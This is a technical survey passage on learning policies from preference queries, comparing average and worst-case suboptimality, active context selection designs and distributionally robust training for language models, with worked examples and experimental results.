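Random arrival is as bad as the G-optimal design when judged by average variance, but much better when judged by average standard error. The rare contexts each have a standard error of 50 but a total probability of about 0.02, so they add about 1 to the average standard error. Their variance is 2,500, so they add 49 to the average variance.

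Zanette and colleagues first bound the loss by the average standard error, then simplify that bound to a rate that depends on d. For random arrival on this problem, the first bound gives m · 1.97/√T, apart from a constant. The bound of Brunskill and colleagues for chosen contexts is m · √(C_B/T), and √C_B is also 1.97. The two are equal because √C_B is the sum of √p_x, which is the average standard error under random arrival. So the factor of √d comes from applying the looser, simplified bound to random arrival, at least once T is large enough for every rare context to have arrived many times.

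With the sharper bound for both, the best design has an average standard error of 1.40, so choosing contexts improves the guarantee by a factor of 1.4. With the looser bound for both, the factor is √(50/3.9), or about 3.6. This fits the result for separate contexts, where the largest possible gain over random arrival grows like k^(1/4). The earlier 25-fold saving in questions is consistent with this because it was calculated for one particular reward function, with large differences in the rare contexts and none in the common one, while the bounds must also cover reward functions with small differences everywhere.

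A method for linear rewards could minimize the average standard error directly, because that average is also a convex function of the shares. But the square-root design has an advantage for a user who cares about both criteria, because its largest standard error is 9.9, only 1.4 times the G-optimal value, and its average is less than a quarter of the G-optimal average.

### Which objective does the tokamak paper set?

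The designs above use p and the features but do not account for how hard each context is. Char and colleagues let the learner respond to difficulty. In a tokamak, some plasma states are stable under almost any control setting, while others need settings that take many simulations to find.

Mehta and colleagues credit the worst-case definition to Char and colleagues, but in their review of earlier research they describe the goal of that work as good average performance over a distribution of contexts. That description is correct, because its objective is the weighted sum of rewards described earlier. In their synthetic tests, Char and colleagues set every weight to 1 and report the loss summed over contexts. No fixed weights can turn this objective into W, because the context that determines W changes with the policy.

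The learner also uses these weights to choose which context to query. Its method, multi-task Thompson sampling, randomly draws a reward function that is plausible given the data. For each context, it calculates how much the best action under this function would improve on the best action tried there so far. It multiplies this improvement by the context's weight and queries the context with the largest product. If a common context with weight 0.9 offers an improvement of 0.1 and a rare one with weight 0.1 offers 0.5, the products are 0.09 and 0.05, so the learner queries the common context, whereas a learner aiming at W would query the rare one.

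The guarantee has the same form as the objective. It bounds the weighted total loss, divided by the largest weighted total that any policy could lose. The bound holds on average over reward functions drawn from an assumed prior distribution, so it takes a worst case over neither contexts nor rewards. For k contexts and n actions, it is

k · (1/T + √(k · n · Γ / (2T)))

where Γ is the maximum information gain. With 7 contexts, 100 actions and Γ as low as 1, this falls below 1 only after about 17,000 questions, and before that it adds nothing to what the definition already implies.

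Char and colleagues remark that, by the theorem, no context will have especially bad results, which may be why Mehta and colleagues also cite the paper for the worst case. The remark is true in the limit, because if the average loss tends to zero, so does the loss in every context with positive weight. At a finite budget, the losses can still differ widely between contexts. If seven contexts have equal weights and equal reward ranges, a normalized average loss of 0.1 can mean a loss of 0.7 in one context and none in the others.

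A learner that responds to difficulty also depends on its model of difficulty. Char and colleagues ran tokamak simulations for seven plasma states, with 200 simulations per trial and five trials per method. Choosing the state by this method gave a lower total loss than choosing it at random when a single model covered all the states, but random choice did better when each state had its own model. The researchers suspect that occasional erratic simulator results made one state look harder than it was, so the learner kept returning to it without finding much improvement.

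A related problem appeared in a synthetic test with ten contexts of varying difficulty. A model with the same smoothness in every context predicted large peaks where the reward was almost flat. The learner used questions to look for these peaks and at first did worse than with randomly chosen contexts, although it ended up performing well. Letting the smoothness vary between contexts restored the advantage of choosing contexts over drawing them at random.

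## What have experiments measured?

Choosing contexts actively beats drawing them at random in most of the experiments in this section, but few of those experiments measured worst-case suboptimality (W). Researchers who prove bounds on W report it only for synthetic functions, where they know the true reward of every action. For language models and control tasks, they report averages or win rates.

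| Experiment | Criterion in the theory | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, test functions | Worst case | Largest gap over 8 to 16 contexts |
| Li and colleagues, control tasks | Worst case | Average return from two sets of starting states |
| Mehta and colleagues, synthetic rewards | Worst case | Median gap and largest gap |
| Mehta and colleagues, language models | Worst case | Win rate, and how often the model abstains |
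| Das and colleagues, language models | Worst case | Accuracy of the reward model, and win rate |
| Verma and colleagues, synthetic rewards | Worst case | Largest gap, average gap and regret while learning |
| Brunskill and colleagues, warfarin and jokes | Average | Average gap |

### Synthetic tests of the worst context

Mehta and colleagues drew ten random reward functions, each taking one number for the context and one for the action. Each learner started with 25 random comparisons and continued to 500. One learner, AE-Borda, chose both the context and the first action. A second chose the action the same way but drew its contexts at random, and a third drew everything at random. All three used the same rule to pick the final policy, so the difference between the first two comes from the choice of contexts.

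AE-Borda had the smallest median and maximum gaps. The median differs from expected suboptimality because a policy that is optimal in 51 per cent of contexts has a median gap of zero however badly it does in the rest. The researchers designed the test to match the assumptions of their theorem as closely as possible, so it is weak evidence about problems where those assumptions fail.

Li and colleagues tested AE-LSVI on standard functions from optimization research, treating some inputs as the context and the others as the action. Every method started with the results of five random actions in each context. Over ten runs, AE-LSVI often had one of the smallest worst-context gaps among seven methods. It did poorly on one function with 16 contexts, four context inputs and two action inputs, where none of the more sophisticated methods beat a simple one that cycled through the contexts. The researchers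 suspect that the methods could not estimate well how much results in each context could still improve.

Char and colleagues also found that a learner that misjudges the difficulty of its contexts can do worse than random choice. Visiting contexts in turn avoids this because every context gets an equal share of the budget, whatever the model predicts. A learner could get much of this protection by using half its budget to visit contexts in turn and allocating the rest by its own rule. Each context would then get at least half of an equal share. If data from one context carry no information about the others, each context's standard error would be at most about 41 per cent larger than under equal shares.

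Verma and colleagues report both criteria for the same policies. Their three reward functions are a square, a sine and a cosine of a weighted sum of 20 features, with ten actions per context. Over ten runs, the version of Neural-ADB that picks the second action by its upper limit had the smallest average gap on all three functions. It also had the smallest worst-case gap on the square and the sine, but not on the cosine, so the best method depended on the criterion only for the cosine.

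One baseline for Neural-ADB used the same kind of neural network with APO's rule for choosing questions. Both methods choose contexts in the same way, so Neural-ADB's lead over this baseline supports the case for comparing good actions. The experiments did not test the bound on W, because the network had two hidden layers of only 50 units, while the theorem requires a very wide network, and the researchers fixed the multiplier for the confidence widths at 1.

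They also do not state how many contexts the maximum covers. That number matters because adding test contexts can raise the largest gap but never lower it.

### Control tasks from an unfamiliar start

Li and colleagues studied problems in which actions affect the next state, using four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, a navigation problem and two plasma control problems. Each learner collected 1,000 time steps of data, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. They measured the average return, or total reward per episode, from the usual starting states and from a shifted set that the learners were not told about.

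From the usual starts, AE-LSVI was mediocre. On the pole task its return was 15.2, while the best competitor reached 19.3. From the shifted starts it did much better:

| Task, shifted start | AE-LSVI | Random queries | Most uncertain queries | Best online result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 16.8 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| Navigation | 22.3 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| Plasma, one target | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
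| Plasma with rotation | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The methods in the first three columns of results could query the simulator in any state. The last column gives the best result among four online learners, which had to run whole episodes. The researchers trained each online learner twice, once from the usual starts and once from starts spread evenly over all states.

AE-LSVI clearly beat the two other methods that could query any state. Its lead over the best of the eight online results was never larger than the standard error of the difference. Picking the best of eight favours the online side, but the evidence that AE-LSVI is better than all of them is still weak.

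The researchers use the shifted start as a proxy for how well a policy does across the state space. But the score is an average over one alternative distribution of starting states, and the average gap under any one distribution is only a lower bound on W. Returns alone do not give even this bound, because the gap also depends on the best achievable return. For the navigation task, Li and colleagues note that the best achievable return is higher from the shifted start, which lies closer to the goal. A policy could therefore have both a higher return and a larger gap there.

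### Language models

Mehta and colleagues adapted AE-Borda to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They compared it with the same training on randomly chosen prompts. The models were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, in eight combinations with four datasets:

- Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which mixes reasonable questions with requests for harmful help
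- the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built from Reddit posts and comments
- 28,000 instructions for writing haikus
- 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

During training, GPT-4o-mini rather than people chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o judged the finished models. The main score was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before preference training. GPT-4o judged each pair twice with the order reversed, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

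Active selection had the higher win rate, especially late in training. The researchers describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they lacked the resources for many repeated runs. In their introduction, they report a gain of over 13 per cent relative to baseline methods, without specifying a model or dataset. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a win rate of 50 per cent to 56.5 per cent, not to 63 per cent.

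Neither method significantly improved the win rate on the quiz questions. The researchers did not expect training to teach the model new facts, so they measured how often it declined to answer when its answer would have been wrong. Both models rarely abstained in these cases, but the actively trained model did so more often. This score covers only questions where the model fails, so it is more informative about failures than an overall win rate, but it is still an average over those questions.

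The language model version also had less freedom to choose prompts than the theoretical algorithm, which can go straight to the rarest context. In each step it drew 96 prompts at random and trained on the 32 with the highest estimated uncertainty. A type of prompt that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the pool could therefore make up at most 3 in 1,000 of the training data. After 2,048 labels, it had drawn 6,144 prompts. The probability that these included no prompt of a type that occurs once in 10,000 is 54 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for random selection.

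In a separate test with existing preference data, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 100,000 samples. They compared their selection rule, which targets uncertainty about the value of the best answer, with random selection and with a rule that picks the prompts with the most uncertain answer probabilities. Their rule had the highest win rates on the Helpful-Harmless and Stanford data, though these results were noisy too. In the control tasks, AE-LSVI also did better than the method that queried the most uncertain state and action.

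Das and colleagues report larger reductions in the number of labels needed. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews from the IMDb database, aiming to make them positive, and a sentiment classifier provided the preference labels. APO chose the pairs whose features were most uncertain from a pool of 5,000 labelled pairs. A reward model trained on 250 of these pairs predicted preferences on 2,000 validation pairs more accurately than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on a reward model from 500 APO pairs and another on the best reward model from random pairs, which had used 2,000. The APO policy won 60 per cent of comparisons.

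Their second experiment used gemma-2b and single-turn conversations from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They deliberately made the training pool hard. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up about 43 per cent of the available data but 56 per cent of the pool, while easy pairs, with a difference above 3, fell from 19 to 12.5 per cent. They explain that random selection is more likely to hurt in this setting. APO again won 60 per cent of comparisons, this time with 2,000 labels for each method. The gain might be smaller with the original mix of pairs.

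With 2,000 test prompts, a 60 per cent win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the random choice of prompts cannot explain the difference between these two policies. The standard error does not include variation between training runs, and runs that use the same selection rule can produce different policies.

The film-review experiment by Das and colleagues is good evidence that active selection can improve average performance, but it does not test the worst-case claim. Random selection made the reward model less accurate on ordinary validation pairs. Das and colleagues present this result as an illustration of the theorem in which random sampling leaves a constant worst-case gap. In the theorem's example with 1,000 contexts, however, the randomly trained model is 99.9 per cent accurate even though its W is as large as possible.

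A win rate does not determine the average gap either. Suppose a policy beats its rival by 0.1 in reward on 60 per cent of prompts and loses by 1 on the other 40 per cent. Its average reward is then lower than its rival's by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Das and colleagues could have estimated gaps in the second experiment, because their stand-in for the true reward can score any answer. For each of the 2,000 test prompts, they could have sampled many answers, taken the highest score and subtracted the score of the policy's own answer. The largest difference would have been a lower bound on W for that reward model. They plotted the rewards of both policies, but a low reward doesn't necessarily mean a large gap, because the prompt may have no good answer.

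### Warfarin doses and jokes

Brunskill and colleagues measured expected suboptimality in their experiments and averaged each result over 100 trials. On the synthetic problem with one common context and d − 1 rare ones, their method's advantage over the baselines grew as d rose from 5 to 50, which matches their theory.

In the warfarin task, which has 31 features per patient, the method often reached a given error rate with 5,000 fewer samples than the baselines needed, out of about 17,000 combinations of patient and dose. The joke task was to predict which of five popular jokes each of 2,000 users from the Jester dataset would rate highest. The features were random mixtures of the user's ratings of 95 other jokes. The method sometimes needed 1,500 fewer samples in this task, out of 10,000 combinations of user and joke.

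The savings in these two tasks came from the features, not from asking more about low-probability contexts, because all patients and users had equal probability. Under a linear model, a patient with an unusual combination of features can reveal more about the shared weights than another typical patient. The researchers expect the true rewards to be nonlinear in both tasks, so the method worked even though its linear model was probably wrong.

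Three baselines were learning algorithms, and all three received contexts at random. One was a version of the researchers' own method that had to use each context with its deployment probability, so comparing against it is the closest test of what choosing contexts adds. But no baseline chose its contexts without using p, as a G-optimal design does, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of knowing p from the benefit of choosing contexts. In the earlier calculation for the synthetic problem with d = 50, the G-optimal design had almost the same error rate as the design that uses p, so a test with a G-optimal baseline might have found little difference.

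The researchers also tested the method with an estimate of the distribution p instead of the exact one. They made the estimate from a random sample of about 1,400 patients or 500 users, a quarter the size of the full set of contexts. The results were sometimes slightly worse than with the exact distribution, but the method still consistently beat the baselines.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic and real data support their theory, which also concerns the average gap.

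### Why the average is easier to measure

Suppose we test a fixed policy on m contexts drawn at random from the deployment distribution and can measure the gap in each. The average of these gaps estimates E_p with a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap. If gaps lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so 2,000 contexts give a standard error of at most about 0.011.

Rare failures make the relative error larger. Policy B from the first section loses 0.5 in 1 per cent of uses and nothing otherwise, so its σ is about 0.05, ten times its average gap. With 2,000 test contexts, the standard error is 0.0011, or 22 per cent of the average. Quadrupling the number of contexts halves the standard error.

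The largest gap in the test is only a lower bound on W, because a context outside the test may have a larger gap. A test of policy B on 100 random contexts has a 37 per cent chance of missing the rare context where B fails. Every measured gap is then zero, as is their standard deviation, so the failure can't be detected from the results. A test needs about 300 random contexts to include the rare one with 95 per cent probability.

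If we see no failure in m random contexts, we can still limit how often failures occur. Let q be the probability of a failure, such as a gap above 0.02. The chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^m, which is about exp(−qm). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / m ≈ 3/m

If a policy passes m tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most about 3/m of uses. After 2,000 such tests, the limit is 0.15 per cent, which still allows 1,500 failures in a million uses. The tests do not limit how large those failures are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most about 0.02 + 0.0015 at the same confidence level, but the worst-case gap W could still be 1.

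Noise adds an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy is optimal in all 1,000 test contexts, but we measure each gap with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1. These errors mostly cancel in the average, which has a standard error of about 0.003. But the largest measured gap will be about 0.32, even though every true gap is zero. We can correct this by measuring again in the context with the largest measured gap and using only the new measurements. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the true gap there, and that gap cannot exceed W.

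When the contexts are few and known, we can test them all, as Li and colleagues did with their 8 to 16 contexts. The number of measurements needed grows with the number of contexts. If a single measurement of a gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 100 measurements to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Estimating every gap this precisely for 1,000 contexts therefore takes 100,000 measurements. If all the contexts are equally likely and we draw one at random for each measurement, about 100 measurements are enough to estimate the average gap with a standard error near 0.05, as long as the true gaps vary much less than the measurement noise.

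These calculations assume that we can measure gaps, which requires knowing the best reward in each context. Nobody knows the best possible answer to most prompts. To compare two policies by expected suboptimality, we don't need to know it, because the best reward cancels:

E_p(π₁) − E_p(π₂) = average over p of [r(x, π₂(x)) − r(x, π₁(x))]

It does not cancel for W, since the two policies may have their largest gaps in different contexts. Take two equally likely contexts:

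| | Reward of policy 1 | Reward of policy 2 | Best reward, case A | Best reward, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Context 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Policy 1's average reward is higher by 0.05, so its average gap is smaller by 0.05 in both cases. In case A, W is 0.1 for policy 1 and 0.2 for policy 2. In case B, where a much better action exists in context 1, W is 0.5 for policy 1 and 0.4 for policy 2. Knowing both policies' exact rewards in every context is therefore not enough to decide which has the smaller W.

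## What can be guaranteed when the context distribution is uncertain or shifts?

Expected suboptimality is only as reliable as the distribution p used to calculate it. For example, a hospital estimates its mix of patients from past records, but the mix may change once the policy is in use. Small errors in p have little effect on expected suboptimality if no gap is very large. To guard against larger changes, we can use criteria that lie between the average and the maximum gap, each of which requires us to decide how much change to guard against.

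### Small errors in p

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

tv(p, p′) = ½ · sum over x of |p(x) − p′(x)|

Suppose no gap can exceed G. Then

E_p′(π) − E_p(π) = sum over x of [p′(x) − p(x)] · g(x) ≤ tv(p, p′) · G

The inequality holds because only contexts that become more common increase the sum, their probabilities rise by tv(p, p′) in total, and each gap is at most G. Swapping p and p′ gives the same bound in the other direction. For a particular policy, W(π) can replace G.

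Policy B, which loses 0.5 in a context with probability 0.01 and nothing elsewhere, is sensitive to errors in the context distribution. If the rare context's probability rises to 0.02, B's average gap doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. At 0.04, it reaches 0.02, the same as the average gap of policy A, which loses 0.02 in every context and so is unaffected by the distribution. Sampling error alone is unlikely to make a probability of 0.04 look like 0.01. If 4 per cent of patients were in the rare context, a record of 1,000 patients would contain about 40 of them and almost never as few as 10. A change in the population after the record ends is harder to rule out.

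An error in p can also mislead a learner about which contexts to study. Brunskill and colleagues bound this effect for linear rewards. Because their design includes half of a nearly G-optimal one, every variance stays at or below 4d, before division by T, even if the estimate of p is badly wrong. Moving a probability of tv between contexts therefore changes the average variance by at most 4d · tv. With the wrong distribution as input, the bound on the average loss grows from order √(C_B/T) to order

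√((C_B + d · tv) / T)

with the same multiplier and the same minimum T as before. The last line of the printed proof omits the division by T from the added term, but the preceding lemma supports the theorem as stated. The error in p therefore matters less and less as the learner asks more questions. Since tv is at most 1 and C_B is at most d, even a completely wrong estimate gives a bound of the same order as the one for random arrival.

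To keep the added term d · tv below ε, the learner needs a record of about |X| · d²/ε² past contexts, ignoring constants and logarithms, where |X| is the number of distinct contexts. Brunskill and colleagues give an explicit number, 36d² · log(2d/δ), for their example with one common context and d − 1 rare ones. This is about 680,000 when d = 50 and δ = 0.05. With probability at least 0.95, a record that long puts every estimated probability within 25 per cent of the true one, and the average variance is then at most √(1.25/0.75), or 1.29, times the optimum. These records contain no rewards, so a website may already have enough of them, but a clinic for a rare disease will not.

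### Learning p along the way

If the contexts share no structure, a learner that chooses every context without knowing p can only give them equal shares, and the average gap this guarantees is no smaller than under random arrival. The Explore-Explore-Then-Commit method of Shahverdikondori and colleagues uses random arrivals to learn about p and the rewards at the same time. Contexts first arrive at random until each of the k contexts has appeared at least log(kT²) times. Random arrival then continues as long as the remaining questions are enough to reach the two-thirds shares for the current estimate of p. After that, the learner freezes the estimate and spends the remaining questions on contexts that are short of their share.

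For large T, the average gap is within a constant factor of the best that a learner who knows p can guarantee. The theorem does not specify how large T must be, but the number of draws needed in the first stage gives a rough idea. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, one context of probability 0.9 and ten of probability 0.01, each context must appear 21 times. This takes roughly 3,000 random draws, and the learner can make about 7,400 before it has to start choosing. With 10,000 contexts of probability one in a million each, every context must appear more than 40 times, which takes over 40 million draws.

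Shahverdikondori and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The actions were five films, and the contexts were 14 groups of users defined by age and gender. The table shows average gaps over 50 runs, multiplied by 100, for learners that choose films by their upper confidence limits.

| Questions | Random arrival | p learned along the way | p known |
|---|---|---|---|
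| 2,500 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.28 |
| 5,000 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Learning p did not improve on random arrival with 2,500 questions, but with 10,000 it reduced the average gap by about 40 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. All these results concern the average under a fixed p, so they guarantee nothing if p changes later.

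### The worst fraction of uses

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average gap over the worst fraction α of uses. Let w(x) be the part of context x's probability that falls in this fraction. Then

CVaR_α(π) = (1/α) · max of the sum over x of w(x) · g(x), where 0 ≤ w(x) ≤ p(x) and the w(x) add up to α

Setting q(x) = w(x)/α turns the weights into a distribution that adds up to 1, and the limit on w becomes q(x) ≤ p(x)/α. Therefore

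CVaR_α(π) = max of E_q(π) over all distributions q with q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every x

The criterion therefore also gives a guarantee when the context distribution changes. With α = 0.10, the guarantee holds for every new distribution in which no context is more than ten times as common as before. At α = 1, the criterion equals expected suboptimality. When α is no larger than the smallest probability of any context, it equals the worst-case suboptimality, W.

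Policy A scores 0.02 for every α. At α = 0.10, the worst tenth of policy B's uses consists of the rare context, which has probability 0.01 and loss 0.5, and a further 0.09 of uses with no loss. B's score is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.10 = 0.05, so A is better. At α = 0.25, B's score is 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02 and the policies tie. B is better for any larger α.

This criterion suits a decision maker who accepts some loss but doesn't want it concentrated on a few people, and who can't predict which people those would be. Whoever is responsible for the deployment must choose α, because data can't determine how small a share of users still deserves separate protection.

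A bound on average suboptimality also bounds the average over the worst fraction α of uses, since CVaR_α(π) ≤ E_p(π)/α. If the bound on the overall average shrinks like 1/√T, using it to guarantee the same accuracy for the worst quarter takes 16 times as many questions. A learner that designs its questions for the worst quarter needs far fewer. In the 11-context example, the worst quarter consists of all ten rare contexts plus 0.15 of total uses from the common one. Dividing by 0.25 gives each rare context a weight of 0.04 and the common one 0.6. The two-thirds rule then sets the shares from these weights instead of from p.

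| Design | Average gap | Average over the worst quarter | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrival | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.316 |
| Two-thirds rule for p | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.173 |
| Two-thirds rule for the worst quarter | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Equal shares | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Designing for the worst quarter raises the average gap by 13 per cent and lowers the worst gap by 27 per cent. The learner would need about 2.4 times as many questions to bring the worst-quarter average down to 0.052.

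The same reasoning shows how much data is needed when the criterion is the worst average suboptimality over a set of distributions. This criterion is at least E_q for every q in the set, so the lower bound of Shahverdikondori and colleagues applies with the hardest q in place of p. If the set contains every mixture of two of its distributions, shares designed for the hardest q keep the average at or below the same level for every other q. Controlling the average for the whole set then takes as much data as controlling it for the hardest q, apart from constants and a logarithm.

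For linear rewards, the semidefinite program of Brunskill and colleagues needs only a small change. Instead of averaging the variances t_x over p, the learner minimizes

τ + (1/α) · sum over x of p(x) · max(t_x − τ, 0)

over the design and the threshold τ. At the best τ, this expression equals the average variance over the worst fraction α. At α = 1 the result is their original design, and for very small α it is the G-optimal one.

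### Distributions close to p

Distributionally robust optimization can also limit how far the whole distribution moves, instead of how much each probability grows. With total-variation distance and a radius ρ, the criterion is

D_ρ(π) = max of E_q(π) over all distributions q with tv(p, q) ≤ ρ

The worst such distribution moves probability ρ from the contexts with the smallest gaps to the context with the largest gap. Policy B therefore scores 0.005 + 0.5ρ, capped at 0.5. It ties with A at ρ = 0.03 and scores 0.055 at ρ = 0.10. In the 11-context example, guarding against ρ = 0.10 takes about 50 per cent more questions than the average criterion does. The hardest distribution in that example lowers the common context's probability to 0.8 and doubles the probability of each rare context.

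Other distances protect against different changes. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under q. With KL divergence, A and B tie at a radius of about 0.026, which is not comparable to 0.03 because KL divergence also depends on how much each probability changes relative to its old value. It is infinite if q includes a context with probability zero under p, so no finite radius covers a new kind of user. Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of probability by how far it moves. If the rare context is at distance 1 from the others, A and B tie at a radius of 0.03. If it is at distance 10, the same radius can move only 0.003 of probability, and B scores 0.0065.

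A modeller has to choose a radius and a distance measure, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Wasserstein cost may not match what people consider similar, and caution can lower average performance. Records from different years or sites can show how much the population has shifted in the past, but they don't establish the size of future shifts.

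Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied the total-variation version to language models. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark, where the model must give the better of two answers the higher score. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

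| Radius ρ | All tasks | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.3 | 45.0 | 66.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 44.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 33.5 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

The best overall gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as its standard error, and it combines better reasoning with worse results on hard chat. At ρ = 0.4, accuracy falls by 11 points, which the researchers attribute to the very large class of shifts the model must then withstand. The algorithm may also contribute to the drop. In each training step, it moves a weight of ρ to the examples with the highest loss in a small batch, so at ρ = 0.4 a single mislabelled pair can account for more than 40 per cent of the weight in that step. The algorithm also only reweights prompts already in the data.

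The best radius differed for other methods. When Mandal and colleagues trained policies directly on preference pairs, accuracy peaked at ρ = 0.4 on one outside test set and at 0.8 on another. A developer who doesn't yet have data from the new population cannot tune ρ this way.

The losses in this kind of training are not suboptimality gaps, so a robust training loss does not bound D_ρ. The reward model minimizes the negative log-probability of the labeller's choices. Even for a perfect model, this loss averages 0.69 when two answers are equally good and 0.04 when their rewards differ by 5. Robust training can therefore put most weight on close comparisons, where choosing the worse answer loses little reward. The policy stage maximizes the worst average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. But the labeller's choices do not fix the level of reward for each prompt,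 so they only partly determine which prompts count as worst.

The theory suggests that robustness takes a lot of data and training, although the evidence consists of upper bounds. The bound from Mandal and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε² training steps, with 1/ε² samples each, to bring the robust reward loss within ε of its minimum. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels change within a Wasserstein or KL radius. They prove a bound on the error in the policy's parameters that shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Their proof bounds the error in the loss, then takes a square root because the loss grows with the squared distance from its minimum. That last step may make the proven rate slower than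 the true one.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes guarding only against errors in the preference probabilities, not in the prompt distribution. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, whereas people's preferences stay noisy however much data one collects. This approach is reasonable if developers keep collecting prompts from current users, but it does not protect policy B if a rare context becomes common.

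All these methods for language models learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Their guarantees establish how much data is enough, but not which prompts a learner should send to labellers. The design calculations above cover that choice only for separate contexts or linear rewards.

### Named groups

If the people to protect can be named in advance, the criterion can be the worst average over groups:

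max over groups j of E_{p_j}(π)

where p_j is the distribution of contexts within group j. The result depends entirely on how we draw the groups. If patients in the rare context form a group of their own, policy B scores 0.5. If the groups are two hospitals and each has 1 per cent of such patients, B scores 0.005 and beats A. If one of the hospitals has 5 per cent, B scores 0.025 and loses.

Group-robust training predates the methods above. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trace it to Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who minimized the largest average loss over groups. Ramesh and colleagues adapted the idea to preference training in 2024. Both versions repeatedly raise the weight of groups with high loss during training. The guarantee assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed, so a change in the hospital's own patient mix can still invalidate it.

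Jian and Yang add protection inside the groups. They use one radius for the group proportions, one for changes to prompts and one for the share of preference labels that might be wrong. If up to a share ρ of labels may be flipped, raising confidence beyond a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) no longer lowers the loss. This margin is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. Without the label radius, the ideal margin on a labelled pair is infinite.

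The bound on the parameter error shrinks like n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so extra data from larger groups do not improve it. If a group makes up 1 per cent of randomly arriving users, collecting 1,000 comparisons from it takes about 100,000 in total, while targeted recruitment takes 1,000. A group can also need more data because of the contexts it contains. In the 11-context example, if the common context is one group and the ten rare ones are another, the best design gives each context an equal share of the questions. Reaching a given accuracy in both groups then takes about four times as many questions as reaching it on the plain average.

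Experiments on small models give only mixed support for weighting groups alone. Jian and Yang used an algorithm to sort text about emotions into six groups and then changed the groups' proportions at test time. The table shows the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs in the worst group.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% |
| Group weights only | 76.8% |
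| Changes to prompts only | 80.4% |
| All three radii | 81.7% |

On a Llama model with a billion parameters, group weights alone left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.4 per cent. Most of the gain on the Qwen model thus came from protection inside the groups. These accuracy figures do not measure the worst group's average gap.

Choosing the groups is partly a political decision, and patients, regulators or a hospital's ethics board may have better grounds for making it than the engineer who trains the policy. An algorithm that sorts prompts by similarity can find groups nobody thought of, but it may also split a vulnerable population across several groups, making that population's losses hard to see in the group averages.

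### The largest loss in m deployments

A policy that people use a million times will meet contexts that a policy used ten times probably will not. If the contexts x₁, …, x_m come independently from p, the expected largest gap is

L_m(π) = average value of max(g(x₁), …, g(x_m))

The probability that policy B encounters its rare context at least once in m uses is 1 − 0.99^m. For m = 100 this is 0.63, so B's expected largest gap, L_100, is about 0.32, compared with 0.02 for policy A. B has the smaller expected largest gap only when m is four or less.

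This criterion is within a constant factor of conditional value at risk with α = 1/m. The chance that a particular context produces the largest gap is at most m · p(x), so L_m cannot exceed CVaR_{1/m}. With probability at least 0.63, at least one of the m uses falls in the worst fraction 1/m, so L_m is at least 0.63 times CVaR_{1/m}. Policy B, whose CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.5, is close to this lower limit. An operator concerned about the largest loss in m uses can therefore set α = 1/m and use the designs described above. The operator can forecast m from expected demand, but someone still has to decide whether m should cover a day of use or the product's whole lifetime.

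A small W limits the expected loss in each use, but it doesn't rule out large individual losses, because language models choose their answers at random. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and a safe answer has a loss of 0. The gap for a prompt is then the probability of a harmful answer. A model with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt has W = 0.0001, yet over 100,000 uses it will almost certainly give at least one harmful answer.

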